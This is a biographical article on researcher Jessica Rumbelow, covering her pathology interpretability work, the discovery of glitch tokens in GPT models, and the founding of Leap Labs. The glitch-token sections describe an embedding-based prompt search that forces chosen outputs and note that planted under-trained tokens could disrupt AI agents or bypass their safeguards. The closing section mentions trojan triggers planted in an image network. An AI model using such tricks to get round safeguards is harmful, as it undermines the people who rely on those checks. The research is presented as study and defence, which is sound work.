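# Jessica Rumbelow's career: from medical image analysis and glitch tokens to Leap Labs

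## Pathology research and a first interpretability method, 2019 to 2022

Jessica Rumbelow is a machine learning researcher and the chief executive of Leap Laboratories (Leap Labs), which she co-founded in 2023 to work out what trained AI models have learned. Early that year, she and Matthew Watkins became known for finding "glitch tokens", strings of text that make language models behave erratically. Before that, she spent several years at the University of St Andrews in Scotland, where she trained neural networks on images of cancer tissue and built a method for showing which parts of an image a network relied on.

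Rumbelow came to computer science from art. Her profile on The Org, an online company directory, lists a bachelor's degree in fine art, work as a web developer and creative director, an MSc in Advanced Computer Science from St Andrews and three years there as a research scientist. *Learning to Describe*, a post on the university's computer science blog, identifies her as both a research assistant and a part-time PhD student of Ognjen Arandjelović and David Harrison. Her funding came from iCAIRD, a publicly funded centre for AI in medical diagnostics.

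St Andrews awarded Rumbelow her PhD on 3 December 2024, when she was already running Leap Labs. The university's repository lists her thesis, *Model agnostic interpretability* (2024), under Rumbelow, while its research portal lists it under Cooper. She published her St Andrews papers as Jessica Cooper.

### Looking at a model from outside

Training a neural network adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples. Because nobody writes the rules it follows, the network may classify images very well without its builders knowing which features it uses. Interpretability is research into what a trained model has learned and why it gives the outputs it does.

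A model-agnostic method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, or assumes very little about its internal design. Rumbelow later argued for such methods in a post titled *Why I'm Working On Model Agnostic Interpretability*. They could be applied to a neural network, a set of water-filled pipes or a person in a box with a list of instructions. Their appeal is that they still work when engineers switch to a new kind of model. One reader objected to treating "model-agnostic" and "black box" as synonyms, since a method might use a model's internals and still work on other designs.

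Much of her early work concerned saliency maps, pictures showing which parts of an input most affected a model's output. Gradient-based methods use the network's internals to calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would alter the output. Perturbation-based methods are cruder. They hide part of the image, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. Saliency maps have a mixed reputation, partly because some gradient-based ones explain no more than an edge detector would. When a reader raised this, Rumbelow replied that perturbation-based methods do not have the same problem.

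Her first paper at St Andrews applied the simplest form of perturbation to images of Roman coins. *Understanding Ancient Coin Images* (Cooper and Arandjelović, 2019) used pictures and dealers' descriptions from 100,000 auction lots to train networks to recognise five things on the backs of coins: horses, eagles, shields, cornucopiae and paterae (shallow dishes). The labels recorded only whether a dealer's text mentioned the object, not where it was on the coin. Test accuracy ranged from 72% for shields to 84% for cornucopiae and paterae.

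To check that the networks had learned to recognize the right objects, the two researchers moved a blank square across each coin image and recorded how much the classification worsened at each position. They used squares of three sizes because the objects took up more of some coins than others. The resulting maps highlighted the winding pattern of the cornucopia and the oval of the patera. The journal *Sci* published a follow-up, *Learning to Describe* (2020), the following April.

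### Hierarchical Perturbation

The sliding square has two drawbacks. Someone has to choose its size, and the model has to run once for every position, which gets expensive on the enormous scans that pathologists work with. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, proposed a way round both, Hierarchical Perturbation or HiPe. It works like this:

1. Run the model on the untouched image and note its output for the class of interest.
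2. Divide the image into a few large, overlapping regions. Blank out each in turn and record how much the output changes.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the highest and lowest values in the map so far.
4. Split every region above the threshold into smaller overlapping regions, test those in the same way, and update the map and the threshold. Ignore the rest.
5. Stop on reaching the smallest permitted region, or when no region exceeds the threshold.

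In this example with invented numbers, a model gives an 8-by-8-pixel image a score of 0.90 for "immune cell". To keep the arithmetic short, the regions do not overlap, and each threshold is halfway between the largest and smallest score drops in the latest round alone. Blanking the four quadrants in turn lowers the score by 0.02, 0.60, 0.04 and 0.10. The threshold is 0.31, so only the second quadrant is searched further. Blanking its four 2-by-2 blocks in turn lowers the score by 0.05, 0.50, 0.03 and 0.08. The threshold is now 0.265, so only the second block is kept. The search ends after that block's four pixels are tested.

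The whole search takes 12 altered images, compared with 64 for blanking every pixel in turn. On a 256-by-256 image with one tiny feature, it would take 32 runs instead of 65,536. The reduction in runs is much smaller in practice, because real images usually contain several features and HiPe's regions overlap.

Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison report that HiPe is over 20 times faster than existing model-agnostic methods and produces saliency maps of "competitive or superior quality" on standard benchmarks. One of these was the pointing game, which takes the brightest point on a map and counts a hit if it falls inside the object a human annotator marked. They also ran insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove pixels in the map's order of importance and track the model's output. Speed looks like the clear gain, since a "competitive" method could still score below a rival on some measures.

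The pointing game can penalise accurate maps. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map will highlight the water and be scored as a miss. Rumbelow returned to this general difficulty in a later post subtitled "Why Evaluating Interpretability Methods Is Hard", and the thesis includes a new evaluation method, the Proxy Model Test.

HiPe can also miss features that matter only in combination, as its inventors acknowledge. Suppose the invented image contains two immune cells in opposite quadrants, and either one is enough to keep the score at 0.90. Blanking one quadrant doesn't change the score because the other cell is still visible, so the search examines neither quadrant more closely. If both cells were in the same quadrant, blanking it in the first round would lower the score sharply, but the search could still miss them as soon as a later split separated them.

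The paper appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition* as *Believe the HiPe* (2022), and her HiPe poster tied for first place at the Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop the same year, according to her profile by MATS, the AI safety program she joined next.

### The immune cells

According to Leap Labs' company page, Rumbelow was building pathology systems in 2019 when she began to wonder what they had learned. She found the existing tools disappointing and started making her own, and discovered that sometimes "her models knew things that she didn't". She gave a more specific account in an interview with the podcast Latent Space, summarised in Summify's *Automating Scientific Discovery*. A network could identify immune cells in a way that human pathologists could neither understand nor reproduce, and she wanted to know what signal it had found.

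Lymphocytes are white blood cells that respond to tumours. Their number, type and position in the tissue help predict a patient's outcome. To tell the types apart, technicians normally apply antibodies that attach to particular proteins on the cell surface and glow under the microscope. One of these proteins, CD3, marks T cells. Staining a slide for several proteins this way takes about nine hours and uses more than $70 of reagents. Hoechst, a blue dye, takes ten minutes and costs pennies, but it binds to DNA and leaves the surface proteins invisible. Pathologists therefore had no reason to think a Hoechst image could show which cells carry CD3.

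In *Hoechst Is All You Need*, Cooper, Um and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify cells from Hoechst images alone. They stained the same tissue with Hoechst and with antibodies, and used the antibody image to label each cell for training. With six lung cancer slides and three proteins (CD3, CD8 and CD20), the network averaged 91% on both precision (the share of its positive calls that were right) and recall (the share of actual positives that it found).

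Those figures need some caution. The researchers cut the six slides into 7,413 patches that overlapped by half, then divided the patches into training, validation and test sets. Unless they kept neighbouring patches together, some of the test tissue had already appeared in training. They also trained on five slides and tested on the sixth, and saw no drop in performance, but a single slide is a limited test.

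The next study, *Lymphocyte Classification from Hoechst Stained Slides with Deep Learning* (Cooper, Um and colleagues, 2022), set the network a much harder task. It used one slide from each of thirty patients, ten each with lung, colon and kidney cancer, and covered only CD3. The researchers cut out every CD3 cell and an equal number of other cells, and masked the background so that the network could not use neighbouring cells as clues. They trained it on 1,159,562 cells from sixteen lung and colon slides and used four more slides for validation. To test it on an organ it had never encountered, they used 690,662 cells from the ten kidney slides.

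It got 80.5% of them right, where guessing would get 50%. This result is lower than the other but more trustworthy, because it tests whether the pattern holds in new patients and a new organ. The score on kidney cells was also slightly above the 77.6% on the validation slides.

It is some way from a clinical tool, though. Only 14.3% of the labelled cells in the slides carried CD3, while the test set was half and half. If the network erred equally often on both kinds of cell, then on ordinary tissue only about four in ten of the cells it flagged would really be CD3 cells. (The published total of 146.9 million labelled cells cannot be right, since no slide had more than 723,458. The published CD3 total is exactly 18 times the number of CD3 images in the dataset, which looks like a counting slip that leaves the 14.3% intact.)

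Some of the errors may also lie in the labels. "Right" here means agreement with an automatic reading of the antibody stain, and such stains are messy. *Computational staining of CD3/CD20 positive lymphocytes in human tissues with experimental confirmation*, by a separate group, used a similar method to label cells on a different cheap stain. That group accepted a 70% overlap between nucleus and antibody signal because the antibody stain can leak past the nucleus.

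To find out what the network had detected, Cooper and colleagues first gave simpler models the area, length, roundness and similar measurements of each nucleus. Those models did no better than chance, which seemed to rule out the simplest explanations. This is a little odd, since the same data show CD3 cells to be smaller on average, which ought to give a classifier some advantage. When the researchers retrained the network on images at half the magnification, which keeps a cell's shape and relative size but blurs the fine detail, its performance on the validation slides fell sharply.

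The researchers used HiPe last. The most important spots on its maps were small and clustered inside the nucleus, and the outer edge of the cell mattered little. They concluded that the network was relying on the texture of the chromatin, the packed DNA and protein in the nucleus.

The magnification test seems the strongest part of that argument. The HiPe maps add less than they might appear to, because Hoechst stains DNA, so removing the background leaves little outside the nucleus for a network to use. The maps also show a location without describing what is there. From "chromatin texture", a pathologist would know where to look but not how to distinguish a CD3 cell from its neighbour.

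Cooper and colleagues had attempted the description in the 2021 preprint, using a technique called feature visualisation. They started from a uniform image and repeatedly adjusted it to raise the network's score for each cell type. The region tuned for cells with CD3 alone filled with small curved shapes. They warned that images made this way do not accurately represent how the whole model classifies.

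According to Live Forever Club's *Jessica Rumbelow*, a 2025 directory entry, her St Andrews networks "outperformed human pathologists". Neither lymphocyte paper compares the networks with pathologists. They support a more modest claim, that a network can do a task that experts had not thought possible from this dye.

Rumbelow has since generalised the question, and it became the basis of Leap Labs' business. In *Scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence*, Rumbelow (2025) asks whether a network that diagnoses cancer well does much the same as a pathologist or knows "something that we don't know". A commenter replied that such discoveries assume both that the interpretation accurately reflects the model and that the model reflects the real process behind the data. The commenter thought the first assumption almost certainly false and the second probably false, given how badly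 models tend to perform on unfamiliar data.

The kidney slides are decent evidence against the second doubt, at least for this one pattern. The first doubt is harder to dismiss. Cooper and colleagues compared HiPe's maps with maps from the older sliding-square method, but both methods work by blanking out pixels, so both could miss a feature that matters only in combination with another.

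## SERI MATS and the discovery of glitch tokens, 2022 to 2023

In late 2022, before finishing her PhD, Rumbelow joined SERI MATS, a training program that pairs new AI safety researchers ("scholars") with mentors. The program, now called MATS, lists her in its Autumn 2022 cohort. Its first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 scholars and seven mentors, and ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. Rumbelow's fellow scholars included Dane Sherburn, who tied with her for first place at the workshop where she presented her HiPe poster, and Matthew Watkins, with whom she moved from images to language models.

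### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or some other string. GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models, share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

OpenAI built that vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in sample text, merges it into a new token, and repeats. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into several. A long string gets its own token only if it appeared very often in the sample.

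The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. In the smallest GPT-2, the list has 768 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the model, and tokens with related meanings tend to end up near one another. As output, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next.

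### Searching for prompts

Rumbelow and Watkins discovered glitch tokens as a by-product of their work on finding prompts that make a language model produce a chosen output. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe the method in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 February 2023.

The idea came from feature visualisation, the technique of adjusting an image to raise a network's score, which Rumbelow had already tried on her lymphocyte network. Pixels suit this approach because their values can change by tiny amounts. Tokens don't, since nothing lies halfway between "cat" and "dog" in the vocabulary. Embeddings are continuous, however, so the pair adjusted those:

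1. Start with a set of embeddings as the prompt and calculate the probability of the target output.
2. Work out how a small change to each number would alter that probability, and shift the numbers in the direction that raises it.
3. Pull the embeddings back towards those of real tokens, because most points in the space correspond to no token at all.
4. Repeat until the prompt of real tokens gives the target a high probability.

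Rumbelow explained in a comment that for targets longer than one token, the code could maximise the average probability across the positions, though this took much longer.

One reader tried a variant of the method on a paragraph about COVID and found that changing a few tokens was enough to make GPT-2 continue with " 74" more than 99.5% of the time. The same reader pointed out that such attacks dated back to at least 2019. Rumbelow and Watkins called their method model-agnostic, which is true only in a loose sense, because it should work on other designs of language model but needs access to the model's embeddings and internal calculations. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's embeddings, so the examples in the post come from GPT-2.

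### Odd strings in the middle

The search works only if neighbouring embeddings have related meanings. Rumbelow and Watkins checked this with k-means clustering, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups and keeps moving each group's centre to the average of its members until the groups stop changing. Most of the groups made sense. To see what each one was about, they looked up the real token nearest its centre.

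They expected a typical member of the group. Over many runs they kept getting the same handful of strings, which were rarely in the group at all. Among them were " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The space at the start of the first two is part of the token.)

They first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the smallest embeddings, meaning the ones closest to zero. Their second guess, that the tokens lay near the centre of the cloud of all 50,257 token embeddings, held up better. In GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, tokens are on average 1.003 units from the centre, while " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 away. This would explain the clustering result. The average of a scattered group lies nearer the centre of the cloud than its members do, so a token already near the centre can be closer to that average than any member of the group is.

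Closeness to the centre of the embedding space was a useful clue for finding glitch tokens, but not all of them were close to it. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, published a day later, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported the reverse pattern in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, where the tokens nearest the centre were everyday ones such as " It" and " This", and the odd strings were among the farthest away. Even in the smallest GPT-2, "soDeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity", both on the pair's own list of anomalous tokens, are among the farthest from the centre.

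### "You are a banana"

Web searches for the strings turned up little, so the pair asked ChatGPT about them. It treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute" and answered "182" when asked to repeat " TheNitromeFan". With most of the other strings, it stalled after the opening quotation mark.

ChatGPT was changing daily and had no adjustable settings, so Rumbelow and Watkins switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string and set the model's temperature to 0. At that setting the model always outputs the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same answer.

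When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", the model output "You're a jerk." For "EStreamFrame", it gave a different glitch token, "SpaceEngineers". In response to one request for " petertodd", it spelled out "nothing is fair in this world of madness" with hyphens between the letters. For " guiActiveUn", it output "You are not a robot" about half the time and "You are a banana" the other half, even at temperature 0. The pair guessed that the model's top scores were almost tied in such cases, so tiny rounding errors determined which output it gave.

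These are selected examples from many thousands of completions, and the typical one was duller. Rumbelow and Watkins never found out why about 15% of the completions, by their estimate, contained " newcom", an ordinary fragment of "newcomer" that the models could repeat without trouble.

To compile a fuller list, they ran all 50,257 tokens through davinci-instruct-beta and discarded those it repeated correctly. They gave the few thousand that remained to ChatGPT in batches of 50, which cut the number to 374. They called about 133 of these "truly weird", a count that soon rose to 141. The other 241 were "merely confused", mostly word fragments that ChatGPT completed, such as "ysics", which it turned into "physics". The pair acknowledged that the line between the two groups was fuzzy, and " Leilan" and "aterasu" appear on both published lists.

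The second post includes a more controlled test. The researchers showed three models some examples of a string followed by its exact copy, then gave them a new string to copy. They used 85 anomalous tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings.

| Model | Anomalous tokens copied | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
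| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

This is better evidence than the insults because it has a comparison group. The nonsense strings are the most important part of that group because GPT-J copied every one of them, so unfamiliar text was not the problem. The tokenizer splits a nonsense string into several commonly used tokens but encodes " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token.

### Where the strings came from

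Rumbelow and Watkins offered what they called a possible, partial explanation. OpenAI built the vocabulary from raw web text but trained the models on more carefully filtered text. A string that was common in the raw text but almost absent after filtering would have a token that the model had hardly ever processed.

*SolidGoldMagikarp III*, published on 14 February, traced most of the strings to repetitive parts of the web. Several were usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum where members count upwards one post at a time. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" came from the code behind a shopping site. Ten tokens came from the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program, and a cluster that included " Leilan" came from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. The Japanese for "thirty-one" was also a token, apparently because the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins, known for its 31 flavours, had once sponsored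 a dungeon in that game.

The strings' origins show only that they were common in the data used to build the vocabulary. The explanation also depends on their being rare in the training data. A commenter on the first post checked OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and found that 99 of the tokens never occurred in it. Others, such as " petertodd", were very rare.

The commenter also suggested a mechanism. If a token never appears in the training text, its input embedding gets no training signal and stays near its random starting value. The model does learn to give the token a very low output score every time, because it is never the right answer. The model would therefore have trouble repeating the token, since it has not learned to use it as input and has learned to avoid it as output.

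GPT-2 complicates this because it uses the same numbers to represent tokens as input and output ("tied" embeddings), so any change that training makes to keep a token out of the output also changes how the model represents it as input. That may be why GPT-2 and GPT-J look different, but it can't explain why the smallest and largest GPT-2 models differ.

The mechanism explains why the model fails to repeat a token, but it explains much less about why the model responds with an insult or mentions a banana instead. Rumbelow acknowledged this in Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*, where she gave the same account of the two datasets and added that it "doesn't really fully explain the extent of the weirdness".

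The posts credit the work to both researchers without specifying who did which part. The prompt search looks closer to Rumbelow's earlier research, and she answered questions about its code. Watkins was more visible in the work on the strings' origins and posted new findings daily on Twitter.

Rumbelow and Watkins may not have been the first to notice SolidGoldMagikarp, the most famous glitch token. In a Twitter thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), one user picked it and credited another user for it. A reply dated 2 February, three days before the LessWrong post, described using such tokens to tell which models were related. Rumbelow and Watkins dated their own find to mid-January. They clearly added the systematic search, the list and the tests.

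### Press coverage and the patch

Vice's reporters tried some of the strings in ChatGPT. It repeated "TheNitroFan" correctly but returned "182" for "TheNitromeFan". When they asked who TheNitromeFan was, it replied that 182 was a number, not a person. The real TheNitromeFan told Vice it was amusing that a "supposedly near-perfect AI" could malfunction over a simple word. Futurism then ran Landymore's *Entering These "Unspeakable" Words Breaks ChatGPT*, based on Vice's story.

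In the interview, Rumbelow said the pair were interested in "why models behave unpredictably", particularly when their developers had trained them to do otherwise. Her broader safety concern was how to make sure that a model given strange text doesn't do something unexpected and dangerous. Watkins said that companies were "rushing ahead" without the wisdom to deal with the technology. He also predicted that a patch would leave the underlying problem in place.

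OpenAI did not respond to Vice's request for comment. By 14 February, nine days after the first post, ChatGPT was repeating the strings normally. Rumbelow noticed the change and alerted Watkins. The older GPT-3 models in OpenAI's public testing tool still responded abnormally to them, and Watkins turned out to be right that newer models would too. In June, *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) showed GPT-4 turning the username into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

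On LessWrong, one commenter praised the pair for finding internal anomalies that matched strange behaviour, and offered to help arrange funding. Another didn't understand the excitement and suspected "uninteresting, and perhaps even well-understood effects". The second commenter was roughly right about the cause, but a later reviewer of the post warned against hindsight bias. As far as the discussion shows, nobody who knew how tokenizers worked had publicly predicted that a username would make a chatbot respond with insults. According to Leap Labs, the attention led to the funding Rumbelow used to start the company.

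Within days, the tokens also had a practical use in identifying models. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes how a base model's odd responses to them carried over to the instruction-following versions built on it. An outsider could match several of OpenAI's instruct models to their base models by comparing these responses, without access to the models' internals.

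### What later research confirmed

Land and Bartolo (2024) carried out the fullest early test of the explanation in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They set out to detect glitch tokens automatically, without running every token in the vocabulary through a chatbot, and called them "under-trained" tokens after their supposed cause.

Their method begins with the embeddings. For models with tied embeddings, it takes some tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as blank placeholders, and averages their output embeddings to get a reference vector *u*. It then measures how far the direction of each token's embedding *E* is from that of *u*:

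distance = 1 − (*E* · *u*) / (‖*E*‖ ‖*u*‖)

A distance near 0 is suspicious because tokens that are never the right answer all get similar corrections during training, so their output embeddings end up pointing the same way. For models with separate input embeddings, Land and Bartolo used a simpler measure, the length ‖*E*‖ of the input embedding, because the embedding of an unused token stays small or shrinks. This is close to the first guess that Rumbelow and Watkins had discarded. It seems to have been a reasonable idea that failed on GPT-2 because that model uses the same embeddings for input and output.

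Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make any normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on all the prompts. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 8B had 556, and Google's small Gemma 2B had 3,161.

They could check the cause directly with OLMo, a model whose training data is public. The embedding measures closely tracked how often each token appeared in that data, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. Testing the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, and 175 of them were already on the shortlist produced by the 2% cut-off.

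Comparisons between models that share a vocabulary are perhaps even more convincing. GPT-2 XL had 67 confirmed bad tokens, while GPT-J, which uses the same vocabulary but different training data, had 200. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers built the vocabulary and trained the model on the same dataset, had only 10. OLMo, which uses the GPT-NeoX vocabulary but was trained on other data, had more than 170. Rumbelow and Watkins had proposed that a mismatch between the data used to build the vocabulary and the data used to train the model causes bad tokens, and in these comparisons the number of bad tokens rises with that mismatch.

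In a correction to the original story, " SolidGoldMagikarp" met the study's test for an under-trained token in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, but not in GPT-2, where Rumbelow and Watkins had first come across it. That fits their finding that GPT-2 XL could copy about half of the anomalous strings. The test measures only whether a model can produce a token, so the insults remain largely unexplained.

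Land and Bartolo made Rumbelow's safety concern more concrete. AI agents increasingly process web pages and documents written by strangers, and someone could plant under-trained tokens in them to disrupt an agent or bypass its safeguards. Developers can filter out these tokens once they have identified them.

In September 2024, *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* revisited the list in the third SolidGoldMagikarp post and traced almost every entry by searching OpenWebText and prompting GPT-2. It called the new class "BPE subtoken artifacts", meaning leftovers from byte-pair encoding (BPE). When BPE merges " TheNitrome" with "Fan", it keeps " TheNitrome" in the vocabulary even if that string hardly ever appears alone. Land and Bartolo had also found many such fragments.

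Models released after the ones Rumbelow and Watkins studied also had glitch tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, one of the later posts that link to their work, appeared in January 2025 and covers two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released within the previous month or so.

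## Founding Leap Labs as an interpretability company, 2023 to 2024

By early April 2023, two months after the first glitch token post, Rumbelow had announced a new company, Leap Labs, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It planned to build a "universal interpretability engine". A user would give the engine a trained model, ideally with some of the training data, and get back a readable explanation of what the model had learned.

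Accounts differ on whether Rumbelow founded Leap Labs alone. One early funder wrote that she "launched" it, and other sources call her its founder. According to the company's own page, she secured the money and founded Leap Labs with Jugal Patel. The page lists her as chief executive and him as chief operating officer. It also lists a team of four, an office in London, and plans to hire there and in San Francisco.

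### Principles and aims

The announcement set out strict research principles. An interpretability method should give the same answer whatever random numbers it starts from, and should assume very little about the model's design or the type of data. Every setting should have a theoretical justification. Working in practice wasn't enough, and adjusting a setting until the output looked sensible was worse.

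Leap Labs also listed five aims:

1. Grow interpretability and AI safety "in the real world", partly by creating jobs for researchers.
2. Slow down potentially dangerous broad systems, by publicly demonstrating how they fail.
3. Speed up useful narrow systems, especially in science, where interpretability could reveal patterns that a model had found in a huge dataset.
4. Influence the regulation that the company expected, so that audits of powerful models would rest on good interpretability work.
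5. Make interpretability a standard part of AI development, and eventually put a safety-focused system in every leading lab.

Her case for a for-profit company rested mostly on the first aim. She argued that AI safety needed more good jobs nearly as much as it needed more researchers, and that a business could grow quickly and train people. In the application for her first grant, she also argued that commercial products would pay for long-term research.

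Regulation did come, in the EU's AI Act and in state laws such as California's SB 53, although SB 53 requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, not interpretability work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team now concentrates on detecting and explaining misbehaviour, and that its tools support monitors in daily use but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn to practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The fifth aim has therefore partly come true, but through the leading labs' own teams.

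### Objections on LessWrong

Most of the replies on LessWrong were friendly. One commenter thought that interpretability could only help with very advanced AI if companies had already used and stress-tested it long before. The objections came from readers who mostly shared Rumbelow's concern about AI risk. (The commenters below go unnamed.)

One reader worried that the company's principles could justify research that looked like safety work but made AI more capable, and asked what processes would prevent this. Rumbelow accepted that understanding a model might help people improve it. She thought the safety benefit outweighed that risk, because the improvements would mostly be specific to one model. For example, a developer might discover a bias in one area and retrain the model with more varied data from that area. She was still thinking about the problem and asked for more input.

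Her reply didn't describe any processes. The argument about specific improvements is reasonable for a single model, but the company wanted every leading lab to use its engine. Many small fixes to the most powerful models could add up, even if none carried over to other models.

A second commenter supported the aims on regulation and real-world use but objected to speeding up narrow systems. They argued that basic insights into deep learning could help capabilities as much as safety and might have very good or very bad effects, so this looked like "possible safety washing". The commenter added that the same criticism applied to much alignment research, including their own. They also knew of hardly any cases where interpreting a deep learning model had taught people something useful about the world.

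Rumbelow replied in Leap Labs' thread that the concern would be fair if the company were building and interpreting advanced broad systems, but it was interested in narrow ones. She linked to three examples of knowledge discovery, including her own lymphocyte study and DeepMind's work in pure mathematics, and asked whether the commenter worried about risk from such narrow systems. The commenter answered "No" about the systems, but "Maybe" about the methods that work on them.

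That "Maybe" seems right. A network that classifies immune cells is unlikely to become dangerous, so the distinction deals well with the risk from the systems. It does much less about the risk from the methods, because Leap Labs deliberately designed its methods to work on any model. The more closely the company followed its principles, the more easily a technique developed for cell images could be used on a large language model. The company did this in 2024, when it applied HiPe to OpenAI's models.

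Finding patterns in scientific data might be harmless and valuable without making advanced AI any safer, and the announcement called it "an important side quest". The commenter had first assumed that this aim was directly about existential risk, but was satisfied in the end.

Rumbelow expected to sell access to the engine, with free or subsidised access for some researchers, but the company might instead release the code openly and charge for a hosted version. When someone suggested that it become a public benefit corporation, a legal form that protects a company's mission alongside its shareholders' interests, the reply was "We're looking into it!"

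### Grants and investors

The company was still looking for money when Rumbelow announced it, and its seed grant of $195,000 came on 14 April 2023. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund lists the grant on its website and notes that its team awarded it under the Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that supports work on risks from advanced AI. The entry mentions the attention that her work with Watkins had received and describes her as having a PhD, although she did not receive one until about 20 months later.

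Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, recommended a further $230,000 for interpretability research, particularly model-agnostic methods. It relied mainly on an outside technical adviser's recommendation. Together, the two grants come to $425,000.

The venture funding is less clear. Speedinvest's jobs site listing, *Leap Labs*, includes the company in the venture capital firm's network and gives it a staff of one to ten, but no investment figure. Another reported backer is the Ride Home AI Fund. According to AngelList's *Invest with Ride Home AI Fund*, its partners are the podcast host Brian McCullough and Chris Messina, who invented the hashtag.

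### Prototype Generation

The company published its first research paper, *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023), in September 2023. The paper returned to feature visualisation, the technique Rumbelow had tried on her lymphocyte network. A prototype is a generated image meant to show what a model has learned about a whole class, such as "flute", and making one requires no test images.

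Feature visualisation was in some trouble at the time. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had argued earlier that year that networks process these artificial images very differently from photographs, so the images may be a poor guide to what a network does with real ones. Tagade and Rumbelow tried to keep the network's internal activity closer to normal:

1. Start with random pixels and adjust them until the network gives every class roughly the same probability.
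2. Randomly resize, rotate and shift the image. This discourages patterns that only work when every pixel is in exactly the right place.
3. Run the network on the image and calculate a loss, which is a number to make as small as possible: loss = −(score for the chosen class) + (penalty for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels).
4. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
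5. Repeat from step 2, for 512 rounds in all.

Without the random changes and the penalty, the procedure tends to produce static-like images that score very high but that a person can't interpret. The standard method also uses random changes, but it has no penalty for sharp differences and builds the image out of waves, whereas Tagade and Rumbelow adjust the pixels directly.

To see whether the network handled a prototype like a photograph, they used a measure from Geirhos and colleagues. At each layer, the measure ranks the network's units by activity, first for the prototype and then for the average of 100 photographs of the same class. It then calculates how well the two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

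They tested eleven classes on two image networks. On ResNet-18, the prototypes averaged 0.54, compared with 0.50 for individual photographs of the same class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. The results on InceptionV1 were similar, at 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40. An artificial image can resemble the average more than a real photograph does because each photograph has its own background and lighting, which a prototype lacks.

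On ResNet-18, the standard method's image of a flute scored 0.31 and the new prototype scored 0.54. For an Alaskan malamute, the scores were 0.22 and 0.53.

Some of this improvement comes from tuning. Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 combinations of resizing, rotating and shifting on the goldfish class, and kept the one with the highest similarity score. They then used the same score to judge the method, though goldfish was not among the eleven test classes and the five best combinations were almost tied. The prototypes still fell short of the paper's formal definition, which required them to be closer to the average than any photograph at every layer. They met this condition at 38 of 67 layers in ResNet-18 and 147 of 224 in InceptionV1.

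In a more practical test, Tagade and Rumbelow used a prototype to predict a model's mistakes. ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown" included a light-skinned face, so they expected the network to do worse on darker-skinned people in gowns. They collected 50 pictures of each group from the internet. Accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people.

With samples that small, a gap of this size could easily be chance. The figures also contain an error, since 72.5% of 50 pictures is not a whole number. The researchers did find that lighter-skinned people were over-represented in the network's training images.

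The prototype for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, had a much fainter face than the one for the gown, so their second prediction was that the network would mistake a cap for a gown when the picture also contained a face. Accuracy on caps fell from 92.3% without a face to 70.5% with one, and the average probability given to "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25, even though none of the pictures showed a gown. This is the better of the two results because they predicted which mistake the network would make as well as when.

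Geirhos and colleagues had also shown that someone can alter a network so that its visualisations mislead people while its classifications stay the same. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledged that they had not addressed this. The problem matters little to a developer checking an unaltered model for bias, but it would matter a good deal to an auditor who didn't trust the developer.

Leap Labs turned the method into a software package, the first version of its engine. The package accepted only image classifiers, so it was not universal. It reported prototypes and "entanglements", which are classes that share features in the model. Cats and dogs might be expected to share fur, but an unexpected overlap could be a sign of future mistakes. The package could also highlight the shared features, or the parts of an image that pointed to each class.

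The package didn't follow the principle about settings either. In its instructions, Leap Labs told users that the right penalty for sharp differences depended on the model and was hard to predict, so they should start at zero and raise it gradually, "a bit like focussing binoculars". The advice is sensible, but it means users adjust a setting until the picture looks right, which the announcement had specifically criticised.

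### Finding planted triggers

A 2024 competition attached to SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, provided an independent test. The organisers had planted "trojans" in an image network, which are hidden faults that make a network give a particular wrong answer when a certain trigger appears. Because the organisers knew the triggers, they could check whether an interpretation was correct, which is rarely possible with an ordinary model.

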